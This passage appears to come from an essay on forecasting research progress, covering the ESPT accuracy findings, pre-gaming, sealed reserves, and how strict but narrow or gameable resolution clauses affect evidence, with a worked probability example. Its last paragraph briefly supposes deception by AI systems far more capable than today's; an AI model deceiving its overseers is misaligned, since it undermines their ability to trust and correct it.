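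Keeping researchers out of forecasting may reduce accuracy less than expected. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, generalists were almost as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, though the experts did better on AI. A sensible compromise is to let researchers forecast each other's problems, publish their reasons, and score them separately on any question their own team could settle.

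I would fund pre-gaming and a sealed reserve first. Both cost little compared with the research itself, and organisers can set them up before the forecast opens, when nobody has a score to protect.

### Is a strict criterion too narrow to matter?

Closing loopholes in a question tends to narrow it. Metaculus tells question writers that "When will the United States collapse?" is a poor question and that asking about the country's score in a 2050 report on political freedom is better. Someone worried about collapse could reasonably object that the new question doesn't cover that worry. *Systematizing epistemics* raises a similar problem with asking whether a particular gun bill will pass the US Senate. Congress could put the same measures into another bill, and the question would resolve NO even though the policy had become law.

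A narrow question can still be informative if its answer depends on the answer to the larger one. Suppose a problem has a 30% chance of yielding by 2029. If it yields, the narrow question has an 80% chance of resolving YES, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. A YES then raises the probability that the problem has yielded from 30% to 77%, and a NO lowers it to 9%, so the narrow question is well worth scoring.

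Now suppose people can game the clause, so that it resolves YES half the time even when the problem hasn't yielded. A YES then raises the probability that the problem has yielded to only 41%. In this example the answer is useful because the clause is strict, and a broader clause that was easier to game would give weaker evidence of whether the problem had yielded.

Forecasters could also give two probabilities, one that the question will resolve YES and one that independent judges will later agree that the problem has yielded. Someone who answers 40% and 25% expects the question's wording to overstate progress, and both forecasts can be scored. The judges may be wrong, but comparing their rulings with the resolutions would show how often the criteria were met without the problem yielding.

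This reply works only if someone knows roughly how often the clause would resolve YES with and without a real solution, and nobody knows that for deception by systems far more capable than today's. Forecasters can still score narrow questions about those systems' predecessors, but the objection applies to the larger problem.
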